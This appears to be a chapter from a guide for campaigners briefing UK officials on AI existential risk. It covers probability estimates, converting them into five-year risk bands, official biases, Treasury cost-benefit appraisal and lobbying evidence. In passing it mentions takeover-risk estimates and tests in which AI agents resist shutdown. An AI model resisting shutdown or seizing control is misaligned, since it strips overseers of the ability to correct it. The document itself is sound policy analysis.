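The firmest estimates use base rates, which are counts of how often something has happened before. Our species has existed for at least 2,000 centuries. With a 1% chance of extinction from natural hazards each century, it would have had about a 1 in 500 million chance of lasting this long, so the real risk must be much lower. This evidence is a little weaker than it looks, because only a species that survived could make the calculation. Ord puts the total natural risk at about 1 in 10,000 per century, nearly all of it from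 supervolcanoes. This method doesn't work for AI or engineered diseases, because people have lived with them for a few decades at most.

Models break a catastrophe into steps and estimate each one. Paul Christiano, who used to lead AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute and recently joined OpenAI's board, has given figures of this kind. Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, reports his view that, if nobody slows down, there is a one in three chance of a superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year. He puts the chance of an AI takeover in the next year at about 10%, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*. If a takeover requires such a system, the two figures imply that one would have roughly a 30% chance of taking over before the year was out. An official who doubts the first step can still discuss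 the second. But both of Christiano's figures are judgements, so the 30% calculated from them is a judgement too.

Expert surveys at least show how widely a judgement is shared. In 2023 the research group AI Impacts asked AI researchers how likely AI was to cause human extinction or something similarly bad. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the survey used four versions of the question, and the median answer was 5% for three of them and 10% for the other. The result therefore doesn't depend much on the wording. It may still be wrong, since AI researchers have no special practice at predicting what happens to civilisations.

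Forecasting tournaments reward people for accuracy and often include "superforecasters", who have unusually good records of predicting world events. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, experts put the chance of human extinction by 2100 from any cause at 6%, and superforecasters put it at 1%, according to 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. The superforecasters earned their records on questions that were answered fairly soon, so a tournament is better evidence about the next few years than about the rest of the century.

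### How far apart the experts are on AI

The best-known estimate is Ord's from 2020, which gives a 1 in 6 chance of existential catastrophe within 100 years. The largest risk is AI at 1 in 10, more than half the total, followed by engineered pandemics at 1 in 30. Ord calls these estimates rough, and they predate every AI system that officials now use, so a campaigner should give the date and add something more recent.

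Answers to the 2023 survey varied widely around the median of 5%. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, analysed the 1,321 answers to one version of the question. The middle 90% ran from 0% to 70%, and the mean was 16.2%. One campaigner could honestly quote the median and another the mean, and their figures would differ by a factor of three. The question also had no deadline, so nobody can convert the answers into a probability over five years.

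Answers depend heavily on who is asked. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the audience at a public event on AI risk at Harvard gave a median answer of about 50% to a similar question before the event began. People who attend such an event are probably more worried than most.

A more careful recent source is the Forecasting Research Institute's repeated survey of a panel of AI experts. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes a round held in May and June 2026, before companies disclosed that summer's incidents with AI agents. The experts estimated the chance of an AI catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's population within a five-year period. If AI progress is slow, their median estimate was 0.08% by 2030 and 2% by 2100. If progress is rapid, with AI matching or surpassing the best humans at both mental and physical tasks by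 2030, it was 1% by 2030 and 10% by 2100.

An official will naturally ask how likely the rapid scenario is. An earlier report on the panel gave a figure of 23%, which was the experts' prediction of what share of the panel would later say that the rapid scenario best matched reality. The figure looked like the probability of the scenario itself, and the Forecasting Research Institute corrected its wording after a reader objected, according to the discussion under its *Introducing LEAP*. Anyone who combines the 23% with the catastrophe figures is therefore treating a prediction about opinions as a probability.

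Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, report much higher probabilities, but for a less severe outcome. They surveyed 272 experts over three rounds in late 2025, letting them see each other's reasons and revise their answers. The experts gave 18 of 24 AI risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if governments and companies carry on as they are. The highest published figure was 21.5%, for AI systems with dangerous capabilities. In this survey, a catastrophe could mean either a million deaths or a loss of $100 billion, so a cyber attack might qualify without killing anyone. This definition is well above the British threshold for "catastrophic" but far below an existential risk.

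Christiano is much more worried than the panels. In *Driverless*, Wells (2026) quotes his definition of a takeover as a situation where AI systems "call the shots" and nobody can stop them. This would be an existential catastrophe even if most people survived. EconoTimes' *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50%* (2026) reports that he puts the chance of a takeover within three years near 50% if AI companies fail to act. A campaigner who quotes the 50% should also quote the condition.

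Longer discussion does not necessarily lead to agreement. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a project that brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI. The worried group, all experts in relevant fields, put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%. The sceptics, mainly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%, more than 160 times lower.

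### Converting an estimate into the official's time window

British assessors score accidents over five years, so a figure for a whole century is no use to them until someone converts it. The simplest method assumes that the risk is the same every year. If the chance of catastrophe in a century is one in six, the chance of avoiding it is five in six. The yearly chance of avoiding it is then the number that gives five-sixths when multiplied by itself 100 times:

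yearly risk = 1 − (5/6)^(1/100) ≈ 0.18%

five-year risk = 1 − (5/6)^(5/100) ≈ 0.9%

Ord's one in six therefore falls in the second-lowest British likelihood band, just under its upper limit of 1%. The two-year figure, about 0.4%, is in the same band. Dividing one-sixth by 100 gives nearly the same yearly probability, but this shortcut is inaccurate for large probabilities. For example, a 50% chance over three years is about 21% a year, whereas dividing by three gives 17%.

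The result depends heavily on when people expect the danger to arise. The table places several of the estimates above in the British bands, although the estimates describe different outcomes and no department has scored them.

| Estimate | Assumption about timing | Chance over five years | British likelihood score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One in six per century, any cause (Ord) | Same risk every year | 0.9% | 2 |
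| The same one in six | All of it in the next ten years, at a steady rate | 8.7% | 4 |
| 0.12% by 2100, AI only (sceptics in the Forecasting Research Institute project) | Same risk every year | 0.008% | 1 |
| 20% by 2100, AI only (worried experts in the same project) | Same risk every year | 1.5% | 3 |
| AI catastrophe by 2030, slow progress (Forecasting Research Institute panel) | The experts' direct answer | About 0.08% | 1 |
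| The same catastrophe, rapid progress | The experts' direct answer | About 1% | 2 or 3 |
| Near 50% in three years if companies fail to act (Christiano, in EconoTimes) | No further risk after the third year | Near 50% | 5 |

In the first two rows, two people agree on the size of the risk this century but differ by two points on the official scale, only because they disagree about its timing.

A constant rate is reasonable for asteroids, which are no more likely to hit the Earth this decade than in any other. It doesn't suit AI, because the danger depends on what companies build and when. Christiano's figures imply a 10% risk in the first year. If both estimates assume that companies fail to act, they also imply a risk of about 25% in each of the next two years. The expert panel's median estimates for rapid progress imply a risk of roughly 0.2% a year until 2050 and about half that afterwards.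 Risk could fall over time because people learn to control AI or because the most dangerous period has passed.

It is best to show officials the converted figure with the assumption behind it, for example: "One in six per century is about 0.9% over five years if the risk is spread evenly. I don't think it is, because AI is improving so quickly." The official can then accept the arithmetic and argue about whether the risk is spread evenly.

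### Words and numbers

Chivers (2026) reports in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* that Christiano warned in September 2026 of a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control in the very near term. In November he spoke of a "high risk" of takeover within three years, and then gave figures of 10% and nearly 50%. Before he gave numbers, a listener could have taken "meaningful" to mean 1% or 40%.

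Intelligence agencies have long had trouble expressing probabilities in words. In 1951, American analysts wrote that an attack on Yugoslavia was a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, one of the officials responsible, later asked his colleagues what odds they had meant. They had all agreed on the phrase, but their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

Agencies now publish scales that tie words to numbers. British intelligence analysts use "unlikely" to mean roughly 25–35%. American intelligence standards define it as 20–45%, and the UN's climate panel uses it for anything from 0% to 33%. Someone who moves from a climate team to a security team may have to relearn the word. Members of the public would probably be surprised to learn that an "unlikely" disaster can have a one in three chance of happening.

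These scales also have too few words for very small probabilities. The lowest term on the British yardstick, "remote chance", covers everything up to about 5%. It therefore applies both to Ord's figure for AI, which is 0.5% over five years if the risk is spread evenly across the century, and to his figure for an asteroid strike in the next hundred years, which is one in a million. That difference matters a great deal for existential risk, but seldom for the questions analysts designed the yardstick to answer, such as whether a government will fall.

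If an official's document requires a word as well as a number, the campaigner can ask which scale the document uses and take the word from that scale. Very small percentages are hard to picture, so it may help to add that 0.9% is about 1 in 110.

### How officials judge probability and size

Three studies tested how officials or other public employees, not legislators, handle this kind of information. None covered existential risk.

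The largest study is *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025), by Jeffrey Friedman, a political scientist at Dartmouth College. Friedman surveyed 1,894 military and civilian national security officials from more than 40 NATO allies and partners. They were attending courses at four defence colleges, and almost everyone invited took part. Each official judged how likely 30 to 40 statements were to be true, for example that NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined. In total, they made more than 60,000 judgements.

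The officials were far too confident. Statements they rated 90% likely were true only 57% of the time, and when they were completely certain, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time. About two-thirds of them would have scored better by answering "50%" to every question. They were also overconfident when they used words instead of numbers. Statements they called "almost certain" were false 32% of the time, and statements they gave a "remote chance" were true 12% of the time.

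Before answering, some officials, chosen at random, spent about two minutes reading about how overconfident earlier groups had been. Their average error score was 0.274, compared with 0.291 for the others. That is a good result for two minutes of reading, but both groups still did worse than if they had answered "50%" to every question, which would have scored 0.250.

These were quick survey answers, mostly about present facts, though the officials did no better on forecasts. The results give a campaigner reason to be wary of an official who is sure that AI could never escape control, and of anyone who is sure that it will. They do not show that officials underestimate tiny probabilities. Events that officials rated at 10% happened 32% of the time, but that does not mean a one in a million risk is really one in three.

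Friedman found a second bias that campaigners could be tempted to exploit. Half the officials estimated the chance that Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS, and the other half estimated the chance of the reverse. Across 280 questions in such pairs, the two averages added up to 110% instead of 100%. People seem to find it easier to think of reasons why a statement might be true than why it might be false. An official who sees one vivid story of an AI takeover may therefore overestimate its probability. It would be fairer to present several outcomes, including some where people stay in control, and ask the official to divide 100% among them.

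In *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?* (2023), the economists Vivalt and Coville studied how 400 people recruited through the World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank responded to new evidence. About a fifth were policymakers, mostly programme officers and mid-level ministry staff, and the rest were aid agency staff and researchers. Participants estimated how much a programme such as school meals would raise enrolment, spreading their guesses over a range. They then saw invented study results, randomly better or worse than they had expected and with wide, narrow or no margins of error, and estimated again.

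Participants changed their estimates more in response to good news than bad, and took too little account of the margins of error, though the evidence for the second result was statistically weaker. The economists calculated that after seeing six studies, a typical participant would expect an effect about 9% too large and would be too sure of it, giving a range of 2.2 percentage points when the correct range was 3.2. Before seeing any results, the policymakers were more confident than the researchers, despite knowing less about the programmes.

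The experiment tested reactions to good news, that a programme worked, so it is unclear how the same people would react to alarming news about AI. Their neglect of margins of error is more relevant, because it suggests that an official who hears "5%, with a range from 0% to 70%" may remember only the 5%. Participants paid more attention to precision when they saw how many people a study had covered instead of a margin of error. But a campaigner should be careful when citing sample sizes. "1,321 AI researchers answered" is strong evidence of what AI researchers think, but asking ten times as many would hardly improve anyone's knowledge of whether AI will cause extinction. It would be more informative to say that about one researcher in twenty answered 70% or more, while at least as many answered zero.

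In *Understanding and Increasing Policymakers' Sensitivity to Program Impact* (Toma and Bell, 2022), US federal employees read about six invented programmes that differed in how many people they reached, how long the effects lasted and what kind of outcome they achieved. The employees gave the highest cost at which they would support funding each one. The sample was 192 people from 22 agencies, according to the Office of Evaluation Sciences' *Understanding and improving how policymakers respond to program impact*.

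When a programme's impact rose by 10%, employees valued it only about 3% more. If the same pattern held for much larger differences, a programme with 1,000 times the impact would seem only ten times as valuable. Nobody has tested differences that large, but they are common in existential risk, and the British impact scale also hides them because it stops at 5. Some employees may have had good reasons for their answers, such as a limited budget, but that can't be the whole explanation, because presenting the information differently changed the answers.

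Showing two programmes side by side made employees 79% more responsive to impact. Giving them the yearly cost per person affected made them 60% more responsive, even though they could have calculated this from the information they already had. A campaigner can similarly put an unfamiliar risk next to a familiar one, over the same period. For example, they could show an official the register's 5–25% for a pandemic beside Ord's 0.9% for an existential catastrophe of any kind, with the number of deaths in each case. This makes the existential risk look less likely but much worse, as Ord's estimate implies.

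### Words for a disputed estimate

An honest statement of a disputed probability needs a range, the sources, the reason for the disagreement and what would change the speaker's mind. A campaigner talking to an official about AI might say:

"Nobody can measure this risk, and serious estimates differ by a factor of a hundred or more. In mid-2026 a panel of AI experts put the chance that AI kills over a tenth of humanity by 2030 at 0.08% if progress is slow and 1% if it is rapid. Paul Christiano, who used to lead AI safety at a US government institute, puts the chance of an AI takeover in the next year at about 10%. Much of the disagreement is about how fast AI will improve and whether people would act on early warnings. My guess is 5% over five years. I'd lower it if independent testers showed that shutdown controls work on the strongest systems, and raise it if companies let AI run their research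 with less supervision."

The 5% is a placeholder, and campaigners should replace it with a figure they believe. They should include the low estimate even if they think it is wrong, because the official may find it anyway and wonder why the campaigners left it out. The final sentence gives the official something to follow up, since the AI Security Institute could find out whether shutdown controls work.

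*Best practices for risk communication from the academic literature* warns that people tend to demand exact information about risks even when none exists. An official who has to fill in a form may well press for one number. The campaigner can offer a best guess and ask the official to show the uncertainty around it on the chart. For irreversible loss of control, an accurate range would cover the whole likelihood scale, which wouldn't help the official rank the risk. The campaigner can then more usefully ask which precautions would be worth taking at both 0.1% and 10%. A one-day exercise would probably be worth running at either probability.

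### The objection that these numbers are false precision

Narayanan and Kapoor, in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that putting numbers on AI extinction makes speculation look like science. They accept that such risks are always somewhat speculative, because concrete evidence may come too late, but say that governments have to set priorities and give little attention to some speculative risks, such as alien invasion. Scientists can estimate the probability of an asteroid impact from physical laws and past craters, but an AI catastrophe would depend on human choices and on technology that does not exist yet, and there is no set of similar past cases to estimate from.

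People sometimes give numbers more authority than they deserve. The expert panel's 23% was briefly treated as the probability of something no one had asked about. Kauk put the 2023 survey question to 241 AI language models and found that their answers clustered around 10%, with the middle 90% between 3.5% and 15.8%. Many people now ask a chatbot first, and an official who tries several will get similar answers and may think that experts agree. The models probably learned their answers partly from published estimates, so their answers are weak evidence for those estimates.

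*A case for nuanced risk assessment*, a reply by a product manager at the forecasting platform Metaculus, argues that probabilities make forecasters accountable because others can check who was right. It also recommends using probabilities alongside scenarios and other methods. Metaculus runs forecasts itself, but the point about accountability is sound, at least for short-term questions. "AI could be very dangerous" is too vague ever to be proved wrong. A single year is also not enough to check "There is a 10% chance of a takeover in the next year", but a forecaster who makes many such statements builds up a record that others can check.

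Officials often treat a missing probability as zero. The British risk matrix has no place for a risk without a likelihood score, and critics have faulted both the Irish and the British assessments for setting aside risks that were hard to assess. Planning that depends on numbers can then leave these risks out. A department that does nothing about a risk is acting as if the risk were small, whether or not anyone has written down a probability. Officials can't reliably call the chance of an AI catastrophe negligible if nobody can reliably estimate it.

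This reply could also be given for an alien invasion, so a campaigner still has to give reasons for thinking that the risk is real, such as tests in which AI agents resist shutdown. The reply doesn't justify giving a precise probability either. It is uncomfortable to tell an official that the risk is somewhere between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 2 over five years, depending on whom you ask, but the experts disagree that much.

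## Making the case for spending money

An official who accepts that a catastrophe is possible still has to justify spending public money on preparing for it. One interviewee told Nathan and Hyams that the Treasury will want to know what "preparedness" means and what return it gives. The UK publishes detailed rules for working this out.

### How the Treasury appraises a proposal

HM Treasury's *The Green Book (2026)* is the British guidance on appraisal, the process of estimating the costs, benefits and risks of different ways to reach a government objective. Departments must follow it for significant public spending and should also use it for regulations, so it applies to a rule restricting AI companies as well as to a stockpile of vaccines.

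An appraisal has four steps. First, officials explain why the government needs to act, and they set specific, measurable objectives. They then list many options and drop those that would miss the objectives or cost too much. Next, they compare the remaining options in detail, always including "business as usual" (carrying on with current arrangements). Finally, they recommend one option. Someone with a single proposal can make this easier by also bringing a cheaper alternative and a description of what happens if the government changes nothing.

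For the detailed comparison, officials put a money value on as many effects as they can, including effects on everyone who lives in the UK. They raise the estimated costs and lower the estimated benefits, because people who propose projects tend to be optimistic. They also calculate "switching values", which are how far an assumption would have to change before the option stopped being worth the money.

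To put a monetary value on saving lives, officials use the value of a prevented fatality. This is the value of small reductions in risk spread over many people, not the price of anyone's life. If a measure cuts each of a million people's chance of dying this year by one in a million, it prevents one death on average. The UK Department for Transport valued that at £2.153 million in 2024, according to Coverdale (2026) in *HM Treasury Green Book Cost-Benefit Analysis Primitives*, the manual for a software package that does these calculations. The US Department of Transportation's main figure for 2021 was $11.8 million, as Shulman and Thornley report in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* That is roughly four times the British value, so a measure that fails a cost-benefit test in the UK could pass one in the US.

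Officials also discount later benefits, giving them less weight than immediate ones. On 28 October 2026 the Treasury cut its main discount rate from 3.5% a year to 3%, which the University of York (2026) describes as the first significant change in 25 years. At the new rate, £1 of benefit in 30 years counts as 41p today, up from 36p.

The change followed the independent *Green Book Discount Rate Review* by two economists, Freeman and Groom (2026). They also recommended a rate of 1.5% for "social insurance", such as pandemic preparedness, because its benefits come when society is doing badly and people need help most. At that rate, £1 in 30 years would count as 64p today. The Treasury seems not to have agreed, since Coverdale quotes the new guidance as telling officials not to use "different discount rates for different types of proposals".

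The old rate included one percentage point for catastrophic risks, existential risk among them, because a catastrophe might stop people from enjoying a project's benefits. This makes some sense for a railway, but very little for a measure meant to prevent the catastrophe. Freeman and Groom kept the percentage point for ordinary projects but justified it differently, as an allowance for benefits that rise and fall with the economy.

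### Shulman and Thornley's argument

Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis justifies far more spending on preventing catastrophes, even if a government counts only the benefits to citizens alive today. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least five billion people. They combine Toby Ord's estimates for AI, engineered pandemics and nuclear war and get a 17% chance of such a catastrophe over the next century.

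They then ask whether the US government should pay for a package of preventive measures over ten years. The package includes prototype vaccines, better protective equipment, monitoring of waterways and wastewater for new diseases, arms control, and research on AI safety.

| Step in the argument | Figure |
| --- | --- |
| Chance of a global catastrophe in ten years, at a steady rate | 1.85% |
| An average American's chance of dying in one during that time | About 1%, ten times the chance of dying in a car accident |
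| Cost of the package | Under $400 billion |
| Reduction in the ten-year risk | At least 0.1 percentage points |
| American deaths prevented, on average | 181,500 |
| Value at $7 million per death | $1.27 trillion |
| Value after discounting at 7% a year for ten years | $646 billion |
| Part of that value that goes to Americans alive in 2025 | $517 billion |

These assumptions are deliberately unfavourable to the package. Shulman and Thornley use the lowest official value for preventing a death and the highest official discount rate, and assume the government pays everything at the start and gets the whole benefit at the end. With the main official value, a 3% discount rate and their own best guess of a 0.5-point reduction in risk, the benefits are over 20 times the cost.

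The weakest premise is that the package would reduce the risk by at least 0.1 percentage points. Shulman and Thornley support it by imagining many possible worlds that fit the evidence, and suggesting that the package would prevent a catastrophe this decade in at least one in a thousand of them. They call this a low bar, but it is still a judgement. On their unfavourable assumptions, the package must reduce the risk by about 0.06 percentage points to be worth its cost, which leaves little room for the estimate to be too high.

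A finance official would also want to assess each part of the package separately. About $300 billion of the $320 billion in itemised costs is for preventing pandemics, although more than half of the estimated risk comes from AI. The AI research would cost up to $10 billion and, on the same unfavourable assumptions, would be worth funding if it cut the ten-year risk by about 1 in 65,000. That is a small reduction, but the calculation doesn't show whether the research would achieve it.

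Shulman and Thornley give future generations only a small role in their case for spending. Longtermists, who are especially concerned with humanity's long-term future, often argue that extinction would be an overwhelming loss because so many people would never live. Shulman and Thornley object that a government that followed this argument would have to accept enormous sacrifices today for tiny reductions in existential risk, and that voters would not keep that government in office. They recommend that longtermists ask governments for policies that pass an ordinary cost-benefit test, which they think would reduce existential risk almost as much as policies based on the longtermist argument.

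They allow for spending on things that mainly benefit future people, such as refuges from which survivors could rebuild civilisation. Longtermists can try to persuade the public to care about these, and the government should fund them if living people are willing to pay. An official can care about future generations without thinking that their interests outweigh everything else. The claim that ordinary cost-benefit analysis gets almost all the benefit depends on cheap measures achieving most of the reduction in risk. If controlling AI required a long halt in development, present citizens would lose valuable technology, and the costs would be much closer to the benefits.

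### A worked sum for a country of 69 million

Suppose a country of 69 million people, about the size of the UK, has a 0.5% chance each year of a catastrophe that kills 2% of the population. That would be 1.38 million deaths, about six times the UK's losses from Covid-19. The average number of deaths per year is:

69,000,000 × 2% × 0.5% = 6,900

A measure that cuts the chance by one hundredth, from 0.5% to 0.495%, prevents 69 deaths a year on average. At £2.153 million each, that is worth £149 million a year. If the measure costs £50 million a year, the benefits are about three times the cost.

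The least certain number here is probably the effect of the measure, so the next step is to make it ten times smaller and ten times larger:

| Cut in the yearly chance | Deaths prevented per year | Value per year | Value minus the £50 million cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One thousandth | 6.9 | £15 million | −£35 million |
| One hundredth | 69 | £149 million | £99 million |
| One tenth | 690 | £1,486 million | £1,436 million |

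The switching value is about one three-hundredth, so the official only needs to know whether the measure cuts the chance by more than that. This is a much easier question for an expert than exactly how well the measure works, and an exercise or a pilot project might help to answer it.

The 0.5% is uncertain too. The calculation multiplies the probability by the measure's effectiveness, so a tenfold error in either changes the estimated benefit tenfold. If both are ten times too high, the benefit falls to £1.5 million a year and the measure is a waste of money.

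The discount rate matters much less. If the government paid the whole £500 million at the start for ten years of protection, the benefits would be worth £1.27 billion today at the new 3% rate, £1.24 billion at the old rate and £1.37 billion at 1.5%. A meeting with a Treasury economist about a danger in the next decade is better spent discussing whether the measure works.

HM Treasury warns against using the official value of a prevented fatality for emergencies or rescues. The example follows this rule because the government buys the protection beforehand and lowers each resident's yearly risk by one in a million. The calculation also leaves out the injuries and economic damage prevented, and including them would make the measure look better.

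### Testing the approach

A calculation can look authoritative even when most of its inputs are guesses. In 2004 the American judge Richard Posner tried to work out whether a particle collider on Long Island was worth running, given fears that it might destroy the Earth. *The Black Hole Case* (2009) explains that he valued each human life at $50,000, for a total of $300 trillion, and doubled this as a "crude adjustment" for future lives. He calculated that running the experiment was $100 million worse than not running it, but admitted that the benefits of colliders were perhaps impossible to determine. At $7 million per life, the lowest value used for US transport, the same lives would be worth 140 times as much.

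Posner was trying to give the collider the benefit of the doubt, much as Shulman and Thornley chose figures unfavourable to their package. This is a good way to deal with guesses if the inputs really are cautious. Posner's very low value per life was cautious, but a sceptic could object to the probability.

If officials can't put a credible value on the benefits, they can use cost-effectiveness analysis, which compares the costs of different ways to reach an objective without valuing the objective in pounds. HM Treasury says officials usually assess defence proposals this way. A proposal to stop AI agents from disabling the electricity grid might qualify for similar treatment. Officials then don't have to settle the disputed probability, but a minister has to decide whether the objective is worth having.

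Tiny probabilities of enormous losses cause a different problem. Removing a one-in-a-million yearly chance that everyone in the country dies would also prevent 69 deaths a year on average, so the official value is the same £149 million. This calculation leaves out the fact that a country can recover from losing 2% of its people but not from losing all of them. *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)* (2014) instead treats permanent ruin as infinitely bad, so no finite benefit could justify any chance of it. But then every option with some chance of ruin is equally unacceptable. A government could neither build a new vaccine laboratory, which might leak, nor refuse to build it, since a pandemic might follow.

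The money could also be spent on other things. HM Treasury's *Green Book Review 2025* (2025) explains that the Treasury doesn't allocate funding solely by ranking projects on their ratio of benefits to costs, so a high ratio doesn't guarantee a budget. A health official might compare the measure's cost per year of healthy life with that of a new treatment. If each person saved lives 40 more years in good health, the measure in the example costs about £18,000 for each of those years. Coverdale gives the cross-government value of such a year as £70,000, so the measure looks good. If it is only a tenth as effective, it costs £181,000 per year, and the treatment may be the better choice.

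A British appraisal leaves out most benefits to other countries because it counts foreign residents only in special cases, such as overseas aid. Suppose the UK could reduce by 0.1 percentage points the risk of a catastrophe that would kill five billion people. By Shulman and Thornley's method, this would prevent about 38,000 British deaths, worth £83 billion before discounting. But the UK has less than 1% of the world's population, so the appraisal would leave out more than 99% of the lives saved.

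Shulman and Thornley suggest that countries share the costs. For example, on their cautious figures, a $1 trillion measure would be too expensive for the United States alone but worthwhile for a group of countries. Each government would still be tempted to let the others pay. A campaigner can therefore show an official two totals, one for residents and one for everybody, and suggest which other countries might contribute.

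### Sunstein's case for looking at the worst outcome

Cass Sunstein, a legal scholar who oversaw US regulation under President Obama, usually defends cost-benefit analysis. In *Averting Catastrophe* (2021), he makes an exception for deep uncertainty, where officials can't say how likely the outcomes are. If one option could end in catastrophe, he argues, it can be reasonable to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad, a rule decision theorists call maximin. Sunstein limits this rule to cases where avoiding the catastrophe would not itself do very serious harm.

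The rule seems to suit AI, since serious estimates of the risk differ by a factor of a hundred or more. An official who can't choose between those estimates can still see that a wasted budget is not as bad as a permanent loss of control.

The economist John Harsanyi gave the classic objection to maximin in 1975. Someone in New York can take a dull, badly paid job there or fly to a much better one in Chicago. The plane might crash, so under maximin they should take the dull job. Sunstein could answer that people know roughly how safe flying is, so his exception doesn't apply. But officials usually know something about other risks too. An official who is sure that a disaster has less than a 1% chance would be ignoring useful information by considering only how bad it would be.

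Precautions can also have terrible worst outcomes. Strict limits on AI might delay a treatment that could have stopped an engineered pandemic. Sunstein himself has criticised precautionary rules that ignore such dangers.

Maximin also works badly for measures like the one in the worked example. That measure makes the catastrophe slightly less likely but does not rule it out, so the worst outcome is still the catastrophe, now with £50 million spent. A government that applied maximin literally would therefore reject the measure. The rule supports only precautions that remove the worst outcome or make it less severe, and very few proposals for reducing existential risk are certain to do either.

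Sunstein's argument is most persuasive when the precaution is cheap and the harm is irreversible. For irreversible environmental losses such as extinction, Freeman and Groom recommend "real options", a method that puts a value on keeping a choice open. A government that pays for a way to suspend dangerous AI agents, for example, can decide later whether to use it. Officials may find this reasoning easier to accept than a rule that ignores probabilities.

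### Why a sound sum may still fail

In the worked example, the measure raises the country's chance of getting through a five-year parliament without the catastrophe from 97.52% to 97.55%. The minister who pays for it will almost certainly see no difference, and neither will anyone else. The "69 lives a year" figure is an average over a very long time, and in nearly every year the measure saves nobody.

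There is some evidence that voters give governments more reason to spend on disaster relief than on preparedness. *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (2009), by the political scientists Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra, compared US presidential election results with federal spending on natural disasters. Voters rewarded the president's party for spending on relief after a disaster but not for spending on preparedness, although Healy and Malhotra estimated that each dollar spent on preparedness prevented about $15 of later damage.

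The study covers American voters and natural disasters, so the effect may differ for a British minister considering AI. Even so, an official who supports a preventive measure may reasonably ask how the minister could get any credit for it.

People say they want governments to prepare. *Majority public support for government action on catastrophic risks* (Kerr, Boyd and Wilson, 2025) reports a 2024 survey of 1,012 adults in New Zealand. Two-thirds supported specific government plans for catastrophes such as nuclear war or engineered pandemics, and only 8–15% opposed the various proposals. Support differed little between left and right. The results could reassure a minister who fears ridicule, but they don't show that anyone would vote for such a plan or give up spending on hospitals to pay for it.

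### Measures that also help in ordinary emergencies

The usual approach is to propose measures that are also useful in smaller emergencies. Backup power keeps a hospital open during a storm as well as during a national blackout. Staff get to use and maintain the equipment, and the minister has something to show before the next election.

These measures also make the calculation depend less on guesses. Suppose the £50 million measure in the worked example also prevents £40 million a year of losses from ordinary power cuts. It then needs only £10 million of benefit from making the catastrophe less likely, and passes even if it cuts the chance by one thousandth.

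Shulman and Thornley make a similar case for their pandemic measures, counting only outbreaks about as bad as Covid-19. One estimate put Covid-19's cost to the United States at $16 trillion, so cutting the yearly chance of another such pandemic by 0.2 percentage points would be worth up to $32 billion a year, more than the measures would cost. Pandemics on this scale have happened about once a century, so the argument doesn't depend on forecasting an unprecedented disaster. This is probably the chapter's strongest argument for officials who distrust estimates of extinction risk.

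But this remedy leaves out some of the most important measures against existential risk, because they have little everyday use. A refuge for rebuilding civilisation doesn't help during a flood. Research on controlling AI systems much more capable than today's may not help with current products, and a ban on building such systems doesn't help with ordinary emergencies such as power cuts.

Justifying a measure by its everyday benefits can also change its design. If officials justify a disease-monitoring system by its savings on winter flu, it may end up testing only for known viruses, because detecting an unknown one costs more and saves nothing in a normal year. When the budget is tight, officials will probably cut testing for unknown viruses first.

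The campaigner can propose both the flu system and the version that detects unknown diseases for the Green Book's list of options, with the extra cost and the extra protection stated separately. If the department chooses the cheaper version, the minister will at least know what it can't detect.

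## Preparing the briefing and choosing who delivers it

A sound case for spending money still needs someone to present it in a form that a busy person will read. Researchers have tested several ways of doing this, often by giving information to randomly chosen policymakers and comparing them with the rest. Nearly all the people in these experiments were legislators, mayors or councillors. Some of the most useful evidence on civil servants comes from a researcher who watched one British team at work.

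### Choosing the messenger

In an American state legislature, a staff member of the Veterans Caucus, a group of legislators interested in veterans' affairs, offered 76 legislators one-to-one briefings. For each legislator, the political scientist Adam Zelizer randomly picked four of 16 bills about veterans to cover. The staffer brought a one-page summary of each bill and talked through the problem, the current law and the cost, without asking for support. Legislators then put their names to 13.5% of the bills on their briefing lists and 8.1% of the others. *How Responsive Are Legislators to Policy Information?* (Zelizer 2018) describes this as a 60% increase.

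The briefings could also reduce support for a bill. One bill contained a serious drafting mistake, and legislators briefed on that bill were about 17 percentage points less likely to vote for it. This was only one bill, but the result suggests that legislators were listening to the content and not just returning a favour.

A year later, researchers compared the staffer with an outsider, a disabled veteran who had been an intern in the same legislature and still knew many of its members. Both gave the same information in person. Legislators supported 26.7% of the bills assigned to the staffer, 13.5% of those assigned to the outsider, and 16.3% of those without a briefing (Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer, 2023, *The Limits of Lobbying*). But by chance, the staffer had been assigned two popular bills disproportionately often. Adjusting for this cut the staffer's effect to 4 percentage points,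 with a standard error of 3.1, so the true effect could easily be zero.

In three more experiments, professional lobbyists for colleges sent research summaries to legislators in another state and asked them to tweet their support. The summaries never increased the share who did, which stayed below 4% in every group. Together, the experiments are fairly good evidence that outsiders struggle to win legislators' public support for an already drafted bill. There is weaker evidence that insiders do better with the same information.

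University researchers may have an advantage over other outsiders. *SciComm Optimizer for Policy Engagement* (Scott, Collier and colleagues, 2023) cites earlier findings that policymakers trust university research more than research from advocacy groups and think tanks. *How New Issues Become Polarized* (Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, 2026), a study of early AI laws in American states, found that academics helped keep support for these laws bipartisan.

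Legislators also influence each other. In *When one state legislator changes their position expect others to follow*, Zelizer (2019) argues from two field experiments that changing one legislator's mind can lead others to follow. Briefing one respected committee member well may therefore be better than emailing the whole committee. ControlAI's supporters in Parliament similarly began introducing the campaign to their colleagues.

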